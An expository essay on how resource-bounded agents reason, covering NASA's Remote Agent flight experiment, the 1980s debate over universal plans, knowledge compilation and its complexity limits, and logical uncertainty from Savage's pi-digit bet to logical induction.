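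Levesque's puzzle about Jack, Anne and George shows what can go wrong. Suppose Livingstone has established that the electronic driver for a valve is either on or off, but not which. The model contains two rules:

- If the driver is on and receives the command "off", it will be off.
- If the driver is off and receives the command "off", it will be off.

The driver will be off in either case, but Livingstone misses this conclusion because it can't establish the condition of either rule. The engineers can avoid this by writing a single rule that begins "if the driver is on or off", as Williams and Nayak do in their example. To avoid it everywhere, the program would have to check every possible state one at a time, which could take too long.

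When diagnosing a fault, Livingstone may therefore keep an explanation that it could have ruled out. When choosing a repair, it may overlook a command that would have worked. Overlooking a working command seems less dangerous than recommending one that doesn't work, but it could end the mission if that command was the only possible repair.

Muscettola and colleagues argue that unit propagation misses little in practice, because their models mostly run from causes to effects and contain few loops. Engineers on the ground can work out some of the useful consequences it would miss and add them to the model in advance.

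They also argue more generally that fast deduction is possible. Experiments in the early 1990s had found that most randomly generated problems in propositional logic are easy, and that the hard ones cluster near the boundary between problems that have a solution and those that don't. Muscettola and colleagues take this as a sign that most real problems are manageable too. That doesn't follow directly, since a spacecraft's problems aren't random. Even if most are easy, the one that comes up in an emergency may not be.

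The Remote Agent's planner had this trouble. It worked well on a six-day test schedule, but when the team shortened the schedule to two days, it sometimes searched until its time ran out. Nobody could know when a fault would force it to make a new plan, and it could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team picked out 25 moments when the form of the plan would change, ran 88 tests around them, and concluded that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times. The team prepared a backup procedure.

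### The experiment in flight

Deep Space 1 had a 20 MHz processor, and the Remote Agent could use up to 45% of it, along with 32 MB of memory. The flight model covered 57 components, including the ion engine, 12 power switches and 8 thruster valves. Since a real fault might not occur during the experiment, the team simulated faults by sending Livingstone false monitor readings. The spacecraft's ordinary protection software stayed on and would shut down the Remote Agent if it took too long to deal with a fault.

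In one simulated fault, the camera's power switch was stuck on. Livingstone recommended further attempts to turn it off, and when these failed it reported that the switch was permanently stuck. The planner then had to make a new plan with the camera left on. Plans for the experiment took 50 to 90 minutes to generate, which was acceptable on a quiet stretch of the journey. Muscettola and colleagues point out that during a comet flyby, the comet would be out of sight before the new plan was ready. A repair that lets the old plan continue can therefore be far more useful than a better plan that arrives later.

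In another test, a device stopped communicating over the spacecraft's data network, and the remedy was to reset its connection. The trade journalist McHale reports that the Remote Agent also correctly distinguished a faulty device from a faulty sensor. An official compared this to a warning light in a car, which may mean that the engine has a problem or only that the light's sensor does.

The last simulated fault was a thruster valve stuck closed. The readings showed the spacecraft pointing slightly the wrong way, from which Livingstone could deduce that one of a particular pair of valves had stuck, but not which one. Switching to a different way of controlling the spacecraft's direction would solve the problem in either case, so the choice of repair didn't depend on which valve was more likely to have failed. This is the same reasoning by cases as in Levesque's puzzle.

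Livingstone worked out each of these faults only after it occurred, by applying the engineers' model and general method to the readings. But the team had chosen the faults and could easily have stored a response to each. The flight therefore showed that a general method could work on a slow computer. It didn't show that the method was necessary. The argument that such a method is necessary rests on the number of faults that could occur on a long mission.

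### Where the software failed

The experiment began on Monday 17 May 1999. On Tuesday morning the engineers noticed that the Remote Agent hadn't turned off the ion engine when it should have. The cause was in the executive, not in Livingstone. Two of the executive's processes were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The team ended the run with about 70% of its objectives complete.

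Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive two years earlier, as they report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A process checks for new information, finds none and goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If the information arrives after the check but before the process falls asleep, the process misses the signal. This requires very unlucky timing, and the error that struck in flight hadn't appeared in more than 300 hours of ground testing.

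Havelund and colleagues had found the earlier error with a model checker, a program that works through every order in which events could happen. Each check took no more than 20 seconds, but building a simplified model of the executive for the checks took about 12 weeks. The team had time for that much work before launch. By Tuesday afternoon the engineers had found the cause of the in-flight failure and written a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because there wasn't time to test it properly.

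Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour run overnight and carried it out on Friday without fixing the error, which didn't recur. But a message from a monitor went missing as the ion engine was starting, and Livingstone's account of the engine was wrong because its reasoning lacked that premise. The mistake was harmless, and the run achieved the remaining objectives.

NASA could therefore say that the experiment had met 100% of its objectives, but this doesn't measure how often Livingstone's diagnoses were right. The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as detecting a failure and recovering from it. The experiment included only a few faults, all of kinds that the engineers had already put in the model. Because the team supplied false monitor readings, the simulated faults didn't test whether the monitors would have correctly classified the raw signals of a real fault.

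People also had to build the model, which meant understanding each part of the spacecraft before Livingstone could reason about it. Bernard and colleagues found that checking the model was one of their hardest tasks, because a small change in one place could conflict with an unstated assumption elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports that NASA later tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on its Earth Observing-1 satellite, but the faults in that test were simulated too.

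## Storing an answer for every situation in advance

An agent that may need a conclusion at short notice could try to work out its response to every possible situation in advance. It would then only have to look up the right response when the time came, and would never need just-in-time deduction. Between 1987 and 1989, artificial intelligence researchers argued about whether a robot could work this way.

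### Schoppers's universal plans

A conventional planning program takes one starting situation and one goal, and produces a sequence of actions. If something unexpected happens partway through, the rest of the sequence may be useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a planner that takes only the goal. Because it has no starting situation to plan from, it produces a *universal plan* instead of a sequence. The plan specifies a reaction to each situation the robot might meet. The robot repeatedly checks its surroundings and carries out the action for the situation it finds.

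Schoppers's example was a robot stacking toy blocks while a baby knocks them over and moves them. When the baby takes a block away, the robot doesn't need a new plan, because it already has a response for the new situation.

In his 1989 article *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*, Ginsberg objected that such a plan would be far too big. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately, which rules out "stop and think". A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can be in 2ⁿ situations, or about 1.1 trillion with 40 sensors.

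At one byte per response, a table for 40 sensors would take up 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk today. But a planner that spent a thousandth of a second on each situation would need about 35 years to fill it. With 60 sensors, both figures would be about a million times larger.

Ginsberg was willing to ignore the time it takes to fill the table, and he didn't insist on a table either. He considered a circuit of logic gates, each of which combines two signals into one, because a circuit can be much smaller than a list of everything it computes. His argument is a count. Suppose the robot only has to decide whether to act or not. There are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to assign "act" or "don't act" to 2ⁿ situations. A gate can be one of 16 types, and each of its two inputs can come from any sensor or any gate, so there are at most

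16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1)

circuits with g gates. For n = 40, the number of circuits catches up with the number of plans only when g reaches about 15 billion. Most universal plans for 40 sensors therefore need at least about that many gates, and each extra sensor nearly doubles the number.

### A circuit that can spell "fruitcake"

The count applies to plans picked at random from all possible plans, which are not the plans anyone wants. David Chapman, who had helped to dismiss theorem-proving for fast-reacting systems two years earlier, made this his main point in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He argued that the same reasoning would prove vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of all the pixels in an image would also need an exponentially large circuit. Vision is possible because images have a lot of structure, and he expected everyday activity to have a lot of structure too.

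Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways, and a universal plan needs an action for each. Chapman replied with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. Its central circuit has 152 gates, and it can copy any stack of lettered blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

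Blockhead has a simulated visual system with a few markers that it can place on parts of the scene. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy. It then finds another block with the same letter and moves a marker up from there to see whether anything is on top. If so, it moves the top block to the table and repeats this until the block it needs is clear. It adds that block to the copy, moves the first marker up one place and starts again. The circuit never distinguishes between different heaps of unwanted blocks, since they all have to go on the table, and this removes most of the 10⁵⁶ cases.

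Chapman admitted that the visual system was unrealistic, because it read the positions of the blocks directly from the program's data. A more important reason why Blockhead doesn't show that storing every answer could work is that its 152 gates hold a procedure, which has to run to produce the right move for a particular arrangement. The markers also record how far the procedure has got, whereas a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense depends only on the current sensor readings. Chapman prepared a method in advance, which is closer to a reasoning strategy than to a set of answers, although Blockhead has no model of the world to reason about.

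*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) made a more direct case for storage. It described a universal plan as a *cache*, a store of results kept for quick reuse, with one reaction for each class of situations. A cache uses more space to save time, which Schoppers thought reasonable as long as nobody took it to extremes. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) calculated how fast real universal plans grow. For N blocks there are roughly N^N situations, but his plans grow only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The plans grow more slowly because they use variables, so one rule about "whatever is on top of block x" replaces a separate rule for every pair of blocks.

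Ginsberg's position was milder than his subtitle. He said he wouldn't try to argue against planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that cover every situation from plans that cover some and mostly store the results of earlier planning. He thought the others would accept this distinction. By then the disagreement was mostly about what happens outside the stored cases, where Ginsberg held that the agent must either plan again or remain limited by what its designers thought of.

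His version of the baby story shows why designers won't think of everything. He puts the first block down, the baby moves it, he puts it back, and the baby moves it again. A universal plan could prescribe the same correction forever. A person would try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. Whether that is a good idea depends on where the baby is and whose baby it is. These facts didn't matter for stacking blocks until the baby interfered a second time, so nobody would have had a reason to draw conclusions from them earlier.

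### Leaving conclusions undrawn

Philosophers have reached a similar view of belief. Anyone who believes that it will rain is committed to "it will rain or the moon is made of cheese", "it will rain or Napoleon was Danish", and infinitely many other such statements. In 1986 Gilbert Harman argued that we have no duty to believe all of these consequences, because "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". This principle of *clutter avoidance* rests on the fact that minds have limited resources.

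Even a consequence that is neither obvious nor silly can be clutter. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) discusses a stricter principle from the philosopher Jane Friedman. She calls a subject junk for a person if settling it would serve none of that person's interests. On her principle, the person must not form beliefs about junk, however good the evidence is. Friedman also describes someone who has to count the windows of the Chrysler Building in a limited time. While counting, he could work out how many miles he has jogged this year, but he would probably lose his place.

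Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think the principle goes too far. Suppose you believe that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You don't care whether he takes one, but somebody asks you. It would be absurd to say you may not conclude that he will. They suggest that if there is a rule against clutter, it governs which questions we ask and consider, not which answers we accept.

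That seems right for a bounded agent too, since most of the effort goes into searching for an answer, and accepting an obvious one takes very little. But an agent's interests change. If you get to work in the rain without an umbrella, you suddenly become interested in your neighbour's. You had both premises at breakfast and could have drawn the conclusion then, but it would have been as useless at the time as countless others you could have drawn.

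The philosopher John Pollock tried to build an agent that reasons in this way. In *OSCAR*, he points out that an agent with a reasonably expressive logic can always construct further arguments, so it will never finish reasoning and has to act on the conclusions it has reached so far. His program OSCAR therefore uses *interest-driven reasoning*. It draws some conclusions forwards from what it perceives, and it also works backwards from the questions it needs to answer, looking for premises that would settle them. To find out whether he will take an umbrella, it would look for a rule with that conclusion, find the one about rain, and then try to work out whether it will rain.

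Many of these questions come up only during other reasoning. In one of Pollock's examples, an agent is planning to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when it discovers that it doesn't know where the peanut butter is. It had no reason to think about this before it started planning.

Pollock also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on conclusions drawn in advance. Most everyday reasoning isn't deduction, and its conclusions are only probable. An agent may conclude that an object is red because it looks red, and later work out from things it already knew that the lamp lighting it is red. It then has to withdraw the conclusion, even though it has observed nothing new. A validly deduced conclusion, by contrast, stays good as long as the agent keeps its premises.

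### Compiling what the agent knows

An agent that deduces could store answers to questions instead of responses to situations. Suppose its knowledge involves 40 *atomic propositions*, which are statements such as "the valve is closed" that contain no "and", "or" or "not". A *literal* is an atomic proposition or its negation, so there are 80 literals. The agent could work out in advance whether each literal follows from its knowledge and keep the 80 answers in a table.

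A *clause* joins literals with "or", as in "the valve is closed or the pump is off". Each of the 40 propositions can appear in a clause as it stands, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3⁴⁰ clauses, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A table with one bit for each would fill about 1.5 million terabytes. The table is this large because clauses can be long. Only 82,240 clauses have three literals or fewer, so those would be easy to store.

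*Compilation* is an alternative to the table. The agent converts its knowledge in advance into a form that lets it answer questions quickly. Kautz and Selman's *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (1996) uses *Horn clauses*, which have at most one literal that isn't negated. In practice these are mostly rules with a single conclusion, such as "if A and B, then C". An agent whose knowledge consists of Horn clauses never has to reason by cases, and the time it needs to answer grows only in proportion to the combined length of its knowledge and the question.

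Not all knowledge fits this form. For example, no set of Horn clauses is equivalent to "P or Q". Kautz and Selman therefore compile the original knowledge into two approximations. The weaker one entails only statements that follow from the original, while the stronger one entails all of those and perhaps more. To find out whether a statement follows from the original, the agent tries the weaker version first. If the statement follows from that, the answer is certainly "yes". If it doesn't follow even from the stronger version, the answer is certainly "no". Otherwise the agent can go back to the original knowledge and reason at length, or say that it doesn't know.

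Kautz and Selman tested a very simple version of this on random problems from the narrow range where such problems are hardest. The largest had 200 atomic propositions and 860 clauses. For these, the weak approximation was a list of literals, typically 132, that follow from the original, and the strong one was a longer list, typically of 188 literals, that together entail everything in the original. To answer a question of the form "P or Q", the program only had to check whether P or Q was on each list. They calculated that the two lists settle about 83% of such questions. A full theorem prover handled the rest.

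| | 75 propositions | 200 propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions without compiling | 258 seconds | 12,962 seconds |
| 1,000 questions after compiling | 51 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time to compile | about 6 minutes | about 65 minutes |

On the larger problems, compilation cut the average time to answer a question from 13 seconds to about a twentieth of a second, and after about 300 questions it had saved as much time as it took. On the smaller problems, compilation took six minutes, and it would have needed about 1,700 questions to save that much time. An agent with a deadline might compile anyway, because it may have six minutes to spare beforehand but not a quarter of a second when it has to answer.

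These were artificial problems run on 1990s hardware, and Kautz and Selman were surprised that the method worked so well on them, since random problems have little structure to exploit. As practical evidence, they cite Johan de Kleer's work on reasoning about physical systems. In that work, a program added useful consequences to its knowledge beforehand so that a fast but incomplete method would find more answers. The engineers who maintained Livingstone's model could add such consequences by hand.

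The compiled form can also become too big. Kautz and Selman give an example with four statements. Anyone who is a computer scientist, a philosopher and a psychologist is a cognitive scientist. Anyone who reads John McCarthy is a computer scientist or a cognitive scientist, anyone who reads Daniel Dennett is a philosopher or a cognitive scientist, and anyone who reads Stephen Kosslyn is a psychologist or a cognitive scientist. Reasoning by cases then shows that a computer scientist who reads Dennett and Kosslyn is a cognitive scientist. To capture all such conclusions as Horn clauses, the compiler needs a separate rule for each combination of conditions, where each condition is either belonging to a profession or reading its author. Three professions require 2³ = 8 rules, and 40 would require about 1.1 trillion.

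Introducing a new term keeps the number of rules small. If a "computer science buff" is anyone who is a computer scientist or reads McCarthy, and buffs of the other two professions are defined similarly, then seven rules are enough. Six define who counts as a buff, and the seventh makes anyone who is all three kinds of buff a cognitive scientist. With 40 professions, 81 rules would be enough. Schoppers's variables made his plans smaller in a similar way, and one might hope that a clever enough choice of concepts would always work.

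### A dinner party that encodes every puzzle

Storing an answer for every situation in advance almost certainly won't work. Kautz and Selman prove this by constructing a single body of knowledge that contains a very large number of hard puzzles.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may each come to dinner or stay away, which gives eight possible guest lists. A rule such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes" has one condition for each person and excludes exactly one guest list, in this case the one with only Bob on it. There are eight such rules, and each has a switch. The agent knows eight statements of the form "if switch 1 is on, rule 1 holds", but doesn't know which switches are on.

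Someone then asks whether it follows that at least one of the eight switches is off. It does, because if they were all on, the rules would exclude every guest list. If the question is about only seven of the switches, the answer is no, because one guest list would be left. In general, it follows that at least one of the chosen switches is off exactly when no guest list satisfies all the chosen rules. The question can be written as a single clause of the form "switch 1 is off, or switch 2 is off", and so on.

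With 50 possible guests, there are 156,800 possible rules about three guests, and the agent needs one statement for each. These statements never change, but a questioner can pose any puzzle made of such rules by choosing which switches to ask about. Deciding whether the rules in such a puzzle can all hold at once is the 3-SAT problem. Cook showed that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in *NP*, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

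Suppose the agent could always compile its knowledge into a short form that let it answer every clause quickly, with both the size of the form and the time per answer limited by some fixed power of the length of the input. The compiled dinner party for 50 guests would then be a crib sheet for every 3-SAT puzzle of that size, and there would be another for 51 guests, and so on. The class of problems that a computer can solve quickly with one short crib sheet for each size of input is called *P/poly*. So if such compilation were always possible, all of NP would be inside P/poly.

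The *polynomial hierarchy* is a series of classes of problems, starting with P (the problems a computer can solve quickly) and NP, in which each level seems to be harder than the one below. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that if NP were inside P/poly, every level above the second would collapse into the second. Most complexity theorists expect that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, though nobody has proved it.

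The result is strong because it holds however long the agent spends preparing the crib sheet, as long as the sheet has to be short. Kautz and Selman state their theorem for questions that are Horn clauses, and the questions about switches are of this kind because every literal in them is negated. Since Horn clauses are a kind of clause, the theorem also holds for clauses in general. Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2002), in *Preprocessing of intractable problems*, developed a general theory of problems in which one part is known well before the rest. Some hard problems become easy after preparation, and others almost certainly don't. Whether a single literal follows can be very hard to work out from scratch, but it becomes easy with a table of answers, which needs only 80 entries for 40 propositions. Liberatore (2001), in *Monotonic reductions, representative equivalence, and compilation of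 intractable problems*, identified conditions under which a problem stays hard even after exponentially long preparation, and showed that problems from several fields meet them.

In 1996, Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* brought this kind of argument back to universal plans. They thought neither side had settled the dispute. They proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and able to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Better notation, such as Schoppers's variables, can't avoid this. His plans for stacking blocks stay small because finding some way to stack blocks is easy. Finding the shortest way is hard, and Bart Selman had already shown that small, fast plans probably can't always find it.

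If either requirement goes, the problem disappears. A full table is fast but enormous. A small program can search for the shortest plan from the current situation, carry out its first step and search again, but each search may take exponential time. (The plan does have to be the shortest. Jonsson and Backstrom give an example in which a less careful planner keeps switching the same thing on and off and never reaches the goal.)

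### Which questions can be prepared

The theorem is about the worst case as problems grow, so a particular agent's knowledge need not be hard to compile, and few agents know anything like the rules of that dinner party. Engineers have had a lot of success with binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test one proposition at a time and merge branches that continue in the same way. A full table recording whether an even number of 40 lamps is on needs 1.1 trillion rows, while a decision diagram needs 79 tests, because at each lamp it matters only whether the count so far is odd or even. Chip designers have used these diagrams to check their circuits since the 1980s. However, Randal Bryant proved that the diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of digits.

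An agent's late observations make its questions long. Suppose it prepares overnight and makes ten observations the next morning. It then wants to know whether the pump has failed, given what it knew and what it has just seen. This amounts to asking whether its overnight knowledge entails a clause with eleven literals: "the first observation is false, or the second is false, …, or the pump has failed". With 40 atomic propositions, there are about 4.7 trillion clauses of that length. The table of 82,240 short clauses would have covered a question about one literal with only two late observations. So even if the agent knows overnight that it will ask about the pump, it doesn't know the whole question until the morning.

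The agent can therefore prepare complete answers when its knowledge is fixed and few observations will come late. If its knowledge compiles into a compact form, such as Horn clauses or a decision diagram, it can add many late observations and still answer quickly. It can also store responses to the most likely situations, which Ginsberg never opposed. Other deductions must wait for the observations, and the agent can prepare only a method for them. If the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, no method will be fast on all of these deductions, so the agent also needs to know when to give up. Kautz and Selman suggest that a robot that can't deduce an answer in time might go and look instead.

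## A bet on a distant digit of pi

An agent that can't deduce in time whether a pump has failed may be able to go and look. If the question is purely mathematical, there is usually nothing to look at, and an agent that runs out of time has to guess. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, saw that such cases were a problem for his own theory. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

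### Certain of a digit she doesn't know

Personal probability measures how sure someone is, and we can read it as a price. If the bettor gives a statement a probability of 10%, she should be willing to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true for 10 cents, or sell one at the same price.

Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this to the 87,653rd digit of pi in *Logical Induction*. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone and is true in every possible situation, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. The bettor must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. She must give 7 a probability of 1 and each of the other nine digits a probability of 0.

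This is no use to her, because it amounts to telling her to be certain of the right digit, and she doesn't know which one that is.

The usual defence of these laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is bound to lose. If the bettor prices all ten tickets at 10 cents, someone who has calculated the digit can buy the right one from her and collect $1, so the bettor loses 90 cents. She was bound to lose, because the digit couldn't have been anything else. But as Garrabrant and colleagues note, the other person only needed to know one logical fact that she didn't. It seems harsh to call her irrational for not knowing it.

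The bettor faces *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts she already has. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast two machines. The output of one depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, which no amount of thinking will reveal. The output of the other depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which a reasoner can work out by thinking alone. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists combining logic with probability among the open problems for any agent that is smaller than the world it reasons about.

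### Hacking's and Good's proposals

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), observing that the problem concerns logical consequence in general, not just pi. He proposed replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Until the bettor calculates the digit, all ten digits are possible for her, so she may give each 10%. Once she has calculated it, nine of them stop being possible and she changes her probabilities.

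The betting argument still partly applies on this view, because she must avoid any set of bets that would lose in every case she considers possible. If she sold a $1 ticket on each of the ten digits for 9 cents, she would take in 90 cents and certainly pay out $1. She can see this without knowing the digit, so her ten probabilities must add up to 100%.

But they would also add up if she gave 91% to the 9 and 1% to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would distrust anyone who was almost sure, without a reason, that a remote digit was a 9, but Hacking's condition doesn't rule this out. The condition also requires less of agents that have thought less. For example, an agent that hasn't noticed that a program produces only one number could meet the condition while being sure both that the number is 0 and that it is 1.

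The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. He allowed probabilities to change through thinking alone, and later called such probabilities *dynamic probabilities*. For example, if the bettor works out that the digit is odd, her probability of a 7 rises from 10% to 20%, although she has observed nothing new.

Dynamic probabilities may violate the usual laws even at a single moment, because obeying those laws takes computation, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains. Suppose a machine lights a lamp if and only if the digit is odd. "The lamp will light" and "the digit is odd" should have the same probability, but an agent that is still reading the machine's program may give the first 30% and the second 50%. Someone who had finished reading the program could profit by buying tickets on the lamp and selling tickets on the digit.

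Both proposals allow the bettor to be unsure, which the standard theory didn't. Neither gives her a reason to settle on 10%.

### Where the 10% comes from

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that we cannot justify a probability for one digit on its own. The best answer to a single question is the truth, and a program that only prints "7" may give it with almost no computation. We therefore have to judge a method by its results on a class of questions.

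Suppose a method assigns a probability that each of many remote digits of pi is a 7, and its penalty for each digit is the square of its error. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a method that always assigns 10% has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Always assigning 0% gives 0.10, and always assigning 50% gives 0.25. Calculating every digit would reduce the penalty to 0 but take far longer. MacFie treats this as a trade-off between quality and the amount of computation, and suggests limiting the computation and looking for the best method within that limit.

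A bettor with no time to calculate does best to answer 10%, assuming that the digits are evenly spread and cannot be predicted quickly. MacFie admits that the choice of class is partly subjective. Remote digits of pi form an obvious class, but the right class is less clear for a question such as whether a new cipher is secure.

### What it is worth to finish

Suppose the bettor wins 100 if she names the digit. A guess is right with probability 0.1, so it is worth 10. She can instead start a calculation that costs c and finishes in time with probability q. If it finishes, she wins 100, and if it doesn't, she guesses anyway. Her expected gain is

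100q + 10(1 − q) − c = 10 + 90q − c

so calculating is worthwhile when 90q exceeds c. If she has an even chance of finishing, she should be willing to pay up to 45.

This assumes that she can still guess at the last moment. If she missed the bet whenever she didn't finish the calculation, calculating would be worthwhile only when 100q exceeded 10 + c. With c = 9, q would have to exceed 0.19 instead of 0.1.

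An ordinary computer can find the 87,653rd digit in about a second, so q is close to 1 and she should calculate. But a machine that had performed a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵ steps, too few for any known method to reach the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, so she should guess that one. To satisfy the laws of probability, she would have to be certain of both digits.

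The same calculation applies to any decision. The *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the value of the time and resources the computation uses. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace the idea to Good, who in 1971 distinguished perfect or "type I" rationality from a "type II" rationality that takes into account the time and resources used in thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a way of controlling a program's search, and chess players' thinking times can be used to test whether people follow it. A computation that couldn't change the bettor's choice would be worth nothing, but one can be valuable without settling the question. Learning that the digit is odd raises the value of her guess from 10 to 20, and learning only that it isn't a 3 raises it to about 11.

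Medicine has more urgent examples. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) describes a program that must decide whether to treat an intensive-care patient who is having trouble breathing. Any answer loses value while the patient waits. The program can run a simulation that becomes more precise the longer it runs, use a simplified model that gives a rough answer sooner but improves more slowly, or follow a default rule that its designers stored in advance.

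Horvitz drew this comparison as curves without numbers, so the figures here are invented to illustrate it. If delay did no harm, the simulation's answer would be worth 40 after two minutes, 80 after five and 95 after ten. The simplified model's answer would be worth 50 after one minute, 60 after two and 65 after five. The default rule is worth 45 and is available at once. The table gives the highest value each method can reach when its answer loses a fixed percentage of its value every minute.

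| Loss per minute | Simulation | Simplified model | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78 after 10 minutes | 59 after 5 minutes | 45 |
| 10% | 47 after 5 minutes | 49 after 2 minutes | 45 |
| 20% | 26 after 5 minutes | 40 after 1 minute | 45 |

The program should simulate if the patient is stable, use the simplified model if he is getting worse, and follow the default rule if he is gasping for breath. Stored answers are therefore most useful when time is very short, even if they are mediocre.

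### Deciding whether to think

The bettor needs an estimate of q to compare 90q with c, and estimating q also takes time. Suppose the calculation costs 30, and q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.01. If she calculates without first finding out which, she gains 90 × 0.455 − 30, or about 11, compared with guessing immediately. If she finds out first, she calculates only when q is 0.9, so she gains 51 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 25.5. Finding out is therefore worth up to about 14.5.

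But she had to do that sum as well. She would need another sum to know whether that one was worth doing, and so on without end. The designers of active logic met this regress when they tried to count the time Dudley spends choosing between plans. Horvitz says in a footnote that designers have to impose some limit on this kind of reasoning. MacFie avoids the regress by assuming that whoever compares the methods can always work out how good they are, which he acknowledges isn't true.

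In practice the agent can stop the regress with a fixed rule. Thinking can gain the bettor at most 90, so she might allow herself to spend 1 on deciding how to proceed and then do whatever looks best. Working out the ideal allowance when the bet is offered would restart the regress, so she needs to have the rule already.

Russell and Subramanian would have the designer do this work by looking for the program that performs best on a given machine in a given environment, counting the time it spends computing. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that this only moves the problem from the agent to its designer, and that such programs are generally hard to design. But moving the problem helps an agent with a deadline, because the designer can do the work before the deadline is known.

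### A market in sentences

An agent needs probabilities to estimate the value of a computation. Garrabrant and colleagues' *logical induction* is a general method for producing them.

They imagine a market for tickets on every sentence of a mathematical language. Each ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true, and its price is the agent's probability for that sentence. Every day a slow, reliable process adds to a list of proved theorems, and the market sets new prices. The *traders* are programs that read the prices and place orders. On day n, a trader's computing time is limited by some fixed power of n, such as n².

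A trader *exploits* the market if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit it. To value a trader's tickets on a given day, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labeling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and the rules for words such as "and", "or" and "not".

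Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked $10 by then, and its tickets are now certain to be worth $1 each. By day 120 it has paid $60 for tickets worth $120, and its gain keeps growing by 50 cents a day. The market can avoid this only by raising the price towards $1.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader can pay 50 cents for a pair of tickets worth at least $1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if tickets had value only when someone proved their sentences, traders would be betting on what is provable, and a sentence and its negation could both be worth nothing. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' rule, the prices of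 a sentence and its negation come to add up to $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds suitable prices. It lists all the traders, caps each one's losses and combines their orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. One more trader joins each day. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders must respond smoothly to price changes. If a trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, it does neither at some price in between.

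### What the market can predict

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on any one input proves it for that input. If this takes one day for the first input, ten days for the second and a hundred for the third, then at that rate the seventh would take a million days. But anyone can write down the sentence "the output for input 7 is 0, 1 or 2" in a moment.

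Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a fast program can generate a sequence of theorems like this, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The market therefore eventually prices each new sentence close to $1 long before its proof arrives. If new sentences kept appearing at prices below 95 cents, a trader could buy each one, wait for the proof and gain at least 5 cents every time, without end. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

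A second theorem covers Savage's bet. Take the sentences "digit number A(n) of pi is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that the digits soon become too distant to compute in time. Suppose no fast method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless series of these sentences in which the share of 7s differs from one in ten. Then the price on day n of a ticket on the nth sentence approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 8 cents, a trader could gain an average of 2 cents per ticket by buying, and if it stayed at 12, by selling.

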